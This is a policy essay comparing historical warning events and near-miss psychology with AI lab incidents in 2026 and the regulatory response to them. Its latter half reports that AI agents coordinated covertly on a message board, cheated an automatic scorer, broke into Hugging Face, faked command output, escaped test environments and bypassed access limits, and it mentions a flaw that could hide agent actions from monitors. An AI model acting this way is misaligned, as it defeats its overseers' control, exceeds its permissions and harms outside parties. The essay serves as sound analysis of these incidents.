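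The Department of Health and Human Services lifted its pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review, known as P3CO, for proposals that might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Reviewers considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer experiment, and whether the benefits justified the risks.

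Only four proposals went through this review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. Epstein concludes that either the respondents didn't know what the rule covered or the rule missed most of the research.

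The review also applied only to federally funded research. A privately funded laboratory could do the same experiment without that review, and Congress kept this limit when it passed a law on the subject in 2022.

Other countries don't seem to have adopted an equivalent pause. The Netherlands had required one of the two ferret teams to get an export licence before publishing its results in 2012. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research. The American policy affected foreign laboratories mainly through American grants, and it didn't always apply to those. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that the pause didn't cover coronavirus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but it required the institute to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original.

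The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory later revived the issue. At a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led one of the NIH's institutes, denied it. Epstein traces the disagreement to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required the special review.

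A much stricter policy followed in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and agencies planned to start applying it in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, and twelve years after the accidents the private laboratories were still not covered.

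### Why only one case produced a common rule

Of these competitors, only the drug makers were all subject to one regulator. Congress could strengthen the FDA without creating an agency or persuading a foreign government. After 2014, American officials used their control over their own grants within months, but they didn't have authority over everyone doing the research. In 1962 nobody could impose rules on the American and Soviet governments, so they agreed only on measures that suited both.

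Having a proposal ready also seems to have helped. Kefauver's bill and the test ban had both been proposed before the alarm, and within a year of it one became law and the other a treaty. The officials who paused gain-of-function funding had an older framework to build on but no general policy, and spent three years writing one. This fits the argument for preparing AI rules in advance. But people had also proposed nuclear disarmament for years before Cuba, and it did not follow, so a prepared proposal may still fail if it threatens what the competitors value most.

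The stakes were also different, because no government believed that its survival depended on getting a new sedative before a rival country did. AI labs under one government are in roughly the drug makers' position, except that no agency yet has the FDA's power to keep their products off the market. The governments competing over AI are closer to the position Washington and Moscow were in.

### Focusing events and new laws

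Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, as part of a theory of why governments take up some problems and ignore others. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people want solved, policies that experts have proposed, and politics, including elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "window" opens for a new policy. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't produce a policy or the majority needed to pass it.

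Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a potential focusing event:

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- concentrates that harm, actual or possible, in a particular place or community;
- becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

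He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. A near-catastrophe can qualify because the harm it reveals need only be possible. A dangerous test result that a lab reports confidentially would not qualify, because the public wouldn't learn of it at the same time as officials. The evidence about the German bomb project didn't qualify for the same reason.

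*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews the conditions that make such events more influential. Suddenness helps, partly because officials can avoid blame by saying that nobody saw the event coming. Severe or widespread harm also helps, as does a persuasive account of the cause, because it narrows the range of solutions that people will consider. Existing agencies and laws matter too, as they did with thalidomide.

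After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed airport security around the world. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws. When an issue is that divisive, each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation and solution. The same could easily happen with AI policy, with one side calling for limits and the other for more spending to stay ahead.

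DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that single events tend not to open a window. More often, one opens after experience with the same problem builds up over several events, sometimes in neighbouring places. An alarm that changes nothing by itself may therefore add to the effect of the next one. But it could also add to the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, if people get used to alarms that end harmlessly.

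Even a new law doesn't prove that officials learned anything, since some laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes. The chance to pass a law is also short. It usually ends when the public and the media turn to something else, so a legislature that needs 18 months may miss it.

### How people judge a narrow escape

Another disadvantage of near misses is that they end well, so people can mistake them for successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied what people learn from events in which luck prevented a failure. In their first study, participants rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or was saved by chance. The manager made the same kinds of decisions in each version. Students and NASA staff rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than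 the one whose mission failed.

In a second set of studies, participants chose for themselves how much risk to take in a simulated Mars rover mission. Dillon and Tinsley gave all of them data on how often the equipment failed, and also told one group about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer at the same stated odds, though they didn't necessarily think failure had become less likely.

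A good outcome is some evidence of safety, but usually not much, and a near miss contains other information. Suppose a lab's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. A serious fault occurs in 1 percent of projects with strong safeguards and 20 percent of projects with weak ones. Half of all serious faults lead to disaster, and luck prevents disaster in the other half. Now suppose a fault occurs and luck prevents the disaster.

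| What the observer takes into account | Chance that the safeguards are weak |
|---|---|
| Before the project | 50% |
| "There was no disaster" | 47% |
| "There was a serious fault, and luck prevented a disaster" | 95% |

With these invented numbers, two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake, but the first person would be leaving out the most important fact.

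Studies of natural disasters have found similar results. Newswise reported in 2011 on studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which both risk professionals and members of the general public took fewer precautions against a flood or hurricane after experiencing a near miss with one.

The same three researchers, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, then found a way to reverse the effect. Their 2012 paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and made riskier choices, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and stresses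 that they are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. It adds that most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens.

Some people may lean towards one reading whatever the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, for measuring this tendency. Less is known about groups. In a summary on PreventionWeb, the researchers ask which reading would prevail in a group where some members had experienced resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones, and they leave the answer to future work. A lab's board or a parliamentary committee would be such a group, and some of its members would also profit from the reassuring reading.

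The earlier near-disasters could be read either as lucky escapes or as proof that existing safeguards worked. Congress treated Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide as a lucky escape that had depended on one stubborn reviewer, though it could have taken the refusal as proof that American drug law already worked. Perhaps the injured children abroad showed Congress what would have happened if she had approved the drug. After the 2014 laboratory accidents, one group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks properly, while another replied that researchers could do such work safely.

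A lab that catches a dangerous system in testing will naturally describe the event as a resilient near miss, in which its monitoring worked. That may be accurate, but if a single alert caught the system, and the lab had nearly switched that alert off to save computing power, the public would need to know that too.

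## The AI incidents of 2026 and what followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents. People who argue that finding a dangerous system leaves the race unchanged would have predicted a different aftermath from people who argue that outsiders would change the race.

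| | If the race resumes as before | If outsiders change the race |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | One lab stops briefly, if at all, and decides for itself when to resume | Pauses last until labs meet a condition that outsiders set |
| Rivals' pace | The same or faster | Slower, once rules or lawsuits reach them too |
| New rules | Promises without penalties | Binding limits on every lab |
| Competition months later | Labs gain as much as ever by being first | Labs choose differently even after the alarm has faded |

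If all four premises of the argument for racing are true, no lab should pause at all while its rivals carry on. The opposing argument is harder to test quickly because it doesn't specify how soon outsiders will act. California took almost nine months to pass its AI law, and early December was only four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, with each copy carrying out a long series of actions on its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had fewer safeguards than the company's public models, and that the company hadn't given them internet access or permission to contact each other. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed.

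Agents had begun leaving messages for each other in May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with the next problem didn't realise it was happening. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out a shared internal service. Staff repaired it, which also happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they got into Hugging Face's systems, took full control of one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

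Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the cause, and the company disclosed its part two days later. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that no law required this disclosure. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature first passed would have required it, and that OpenAI and others had lobbied against that version.

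An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own network, the public might have heard much less about it. But OpenAI discloses some internal cases voluntarily. The day before it admitted its part in the break-in, it described another model that had got out of its test environment.

The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already found the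 answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve their scores.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical. Greenblatt also reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they faked the output of a command in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, in ways that were easy to notice.

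A reassuring reading of these findings is that the agents were trying to pass a test, and better training and isolation could fix the fault. But hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something their developer hadn't asked for, and more capable agents with a broader aim could do far more harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It also said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, which better fits the reassuring reading.

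METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should require labs to give investigators the kind of access after serious incidents that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash.

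The incident fit the conditions for an effective warning shot fairly well. It was sudden, it came while people could still prevent something worse, and after OpenAI's disclosure nobody doubted that AI was the cause. It wasn't very visceral, because the victim was a software company and few people noticed any effect. It also didn't clearly turn people against the race. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

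### Incidents at other labs

Anthropic reported similar incidents of its own on 30 July, and Meta did the same in early August. This made it harder for rivals to blame the break-in on one lab's carelessness.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's follow-up report in September. All four of its incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model then attacked a real company's website in four runs. Similarly, a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made an error, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

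ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that, of the hacks disclosed by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model getting out of a closed test. The others are weaker evidence that models will escape, especially since Claude had reason to believe its targets were simulated. But they do show that models at three labs attacked real systems when they could reach them.

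Milder cases came out in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

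Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and these cases were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September.

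Three labs with separate staff and models disclosed hacks in just over two weeks. That makes a shared cause more likely, such as testing hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. The other labs therefore had their own reasons to slow down, unlike Lab B in the earlier example, which had none because only Lab A's system was dangerous.

### What OpenAI paused

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
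|---|---|
| 7 August | Restricted work on Astra, its next model, because of its hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week halt to some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| About 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with limited access |
| 20 September | Stopped training its most capable models after one of them reached the internet |
| Late September | Called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
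| 1 October | Resumed training |

The two-week halt applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for good results, and only for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra had no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So dangerous conduct and dangerous capability were discovered separately, within three weeks of each other, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each discovery contributed to the slowdown. The exact dates of the halt are also unknown. OpenAI didn't reply when asked when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI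 slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The second stop followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The sources disagree about the dates. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* puts the incident on 2 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* puts the decision to stop within hours of another disclosure, on 25 September, that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. The stop therefore lasted 11 days if it began on 20 September and about six if it began on the 25th.

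It's also unclear when the largest run resumed. OpenAI still had it on hold on 26 August. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October, but doesn't say whether they included the run on hold since August. That run could have restarted in September, on 1 October or later.

OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. It first had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also cut frontier training off from the internet, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told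 them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a lab monitored all its work this way, it would need 1.2 times as much computing power to do the same work. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so this would cause a one-time delay of about 1.6 months. The real delay must be shorter because OpenAI monitors only some of its work. OpenAI is therefore racing more carefully than it was in June, and perhaps very slightly more slowly.

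The pauses didn't stop OpenAI from releasing models. Less than four weeks after restricting work on Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of users, as TMTPost's *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* reported. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next version failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

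### What its rivals did

No other leading lab appears to have announced a halt to training. Anthropic came closest. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That may slow some testing, but it doesn't stop the lab from training a stronger model.

Anthropic also kept releasing models. It published the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Google's strongest public model in early December was Gemini 4. OpenAI and Anthropic each released something new in both September and November, so OpenAI's stops don't seem to have given Anthropic an obvious chance to get ahead, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have waited for OpenAI.

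We cannot tell from release dates whether any rival sped up. As with the warning about Claude Mythos Preview, we would need to know what the labs had planned before July.

Altman wrote in August that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". It did, but the other labs didn't follow. OpenAI's restraint was also quite selective. On 29 September, while its most advanced training was stopped, it unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that during Altman's speech at that event, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacks. A lab that halts training for two weeks can still sell its existing models, so it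 gives up much less than it would by leaving the race.

### How outsiders responded

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* | None |
| August | Members of Congress prepare an "AI Kill Switch" bill | None unless it passes |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown | None |
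| September | Two members of Congress introduce a ban on superintelligence | None unless it passes |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | None |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies must answer, but can develop models as before |
| November | Amodei proposes a law for leading labs | None unless Congress adopts it |
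| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Depends on a judgment or settlement |

The employees' July petition for a coordinated slowdown came a week after OpenAI's disclosure and asked the US government to support an international effort. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Amodei's September call had won support from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. The heads of four competing labs had by then endorsed slowing down, but none had stopped racing. That fits the two-lab example. It's also what one would expect from executives who wanted to look responsible, since they could endorse a slowdown without giving anything up.

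In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei made more specific proposals: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The power to block training matters most here because state regulators lack it.

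President Trump went the other way. He vowed not to "stifle" AI and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. The accord they signed at the White House reflects this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
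- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems, a measure that comes directly from the summer's incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. The text leaves open that the measures might one day become law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". In Gan's model, audits without a limit on speed don't slow the race.

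IANS also mentions a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Better security would make another break-in less likely, but it doesn't limit how fast labs may go. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China reached an understanding on AI, but it doesn't bind any lab, and Trump still refused to slow American development.

The inquiry and the lawsuit have more force. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and has sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, so the inquiry extends beyond the lab with the worst incident. But the FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could more easily punish a lab for misleading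 customers about safety than for moving too fast.

California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. If a court agreed, every lab would have reason to expect the same treatment after a similar incident, which would make careless testing a greater legal risk. For now the state is suing only OpenAI, and a judgment could take years.

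The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further than any other bill. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### What the critics say

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry is that large labs can afford assessments, auditors and resident evaluators but small competitors can't, so the law would protect the companies that asked for it.

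The concern about fixed costs is reasonable, though Amodei's proposals are for leading labs. It applies less well to the waiting period. If every American lab had to wait 75 days on reaching the same level of capability, a lab that was a month behind would still be a month behind afterwards. The leading labs would lose time only against competitors the law didn't cover. Three waits of 90 days, or four of 60, would use up the American labs' average seven-month lead over China if Chinese labs kept their pace, so Amodei would be asking for a rule that sets back his own company. The American labs might lose less of their lead in practice, because Chinese labs learn from American releases and might slow down too.

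The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the proposed ban defines a precursor so broadly that it would make today's AI a crime. If so, the bill has little chance of passing as written. Casar has moved to a narrower version, which suggests that he sees some difficulty with the original.

Other critics think the response was far too weak. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that existing state laws set the bar for reporting so high that companies will disclose only the most serious incidents. Bores's account of the lobbying over New York's law is also relevant to the capture charge. If he is right, OpenAI helped weaken a binding rule before the break-in and backed a call for a slowdown after it. Perhaps the summer's events changed its leaders' minds, or they find a general call easier to support than a specific duty.

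### What else could explain these events

The 2026 incidents did limited harm, so they show how people respond to a mild warning. Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. Thalidomide injured thousands of children before Congress acted, and the break-in caused nothing comparable. A weak response to the break-in is little evidence of how governments would respond to deaths.

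OpenAI also had private reasons to pause. The agents had taken over part of its research network, and any company would want to regain control of its computers before continuing. So the pauses aren't clear evidence that a lab will make sacrifices for the safety of others. No regulator ordered either pause, but outside pressure may also have mattered, particularly in September, when news of the second pause came hours after the disclosure about government websites.

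Raising money gave the labs reasons both to resume quickly and to be careful. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Investors on that scale expect growth, but another hack could frighten them away. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he saw some conflict between selling shares and making those decisions.

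The Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Members of Congress had little time to pass anything complicated during the campaign, and bills that don't pass by early January lapse. The new majority may be more willing to regulate AI, but if it does regulate AI, the election could be as much the cause as the break-in. Some of the responses might have happened anyway. California and New York had passed AI laws before July, and Amodei was already known for warning about AI's dangers.

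Finally, the incidents happened close together. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a strong response would therefore have been hard to attribute to any one discovery.

### Which predictions held

| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No lab pauses while its rivals carry on | Failed |
| Pauses are short and the lab decides when they end | Held |
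| Rivals don't stop training | Held, as far as anyone has announced |
| Rivals speed up | Unknown |
| Outsiders respond to the evidence | Held |
| Their response binds every lab | Not so far |
| Labs race more carefully afterwards | Partly held |
| Labs race more slowly afterwards | No clear sign of it |

The strict argument for racing fit these events worst. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training while its competitors continued, and said its research suffered greatly as a result. That contradicts the claim that a lab always does better by carrying on. The most likely explanation for its decision is that the fourth premise was false, because some of the danger to OpenAI came from its own agents and stopping reduced it.

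Events supported the milder claim, that the race resumes after a pause. Both halts lasted two weeks or less, although the hold on the largest run may have lasted longer. By November the two labs that had disclosed the most incidents were selling stronger models than in July. In terms of the earlier example, nothing that happened reduced the value of racing by anything close to 31. The FTC and California could still impose substantial penalties, but a lab deciding in December how fast to go would have had to guess their size.

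Outsiders did respond to the incidents, as some people had expected. Within five months there was a federal inquiry, a state lawsuit, several bills and a presidential accord, and the heads of the main labs publicly favoured slowing down. But this attention did not lead to a common rule, and the only measure that all the main American labs accepted had no penalties. Of the six premises behind the argument that outsiders would respond, the first two held, because the evidence became public and people believed it. The third held only in part, because outsiders could investigate and sue but nobody had clear authority to stop a training run.

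It's too early to count the lack of a law as a failure. Suppose someone who expects outsiders to act gives a 60 percent chance of a binding common rule within 18 months, and a sceptic gives 10 percent. If the rule is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance of seeing it within the first four and a half months is 15 percent on the first view and 2.5 percent on the second. An observer who started out evenly divided between the two views and has seen no rule so far should now give the first a 47 percent chance of being right. If there is still no rule after 18 months, that falls to 31 percent.

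The pauses are better evidence because they have already ended. OpenAI has said that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, so there will probably be more pauses to compare. The next one would differ significantly from those in 2026 if an outside body decided when it ended, or if a second lab stopped at the same time.
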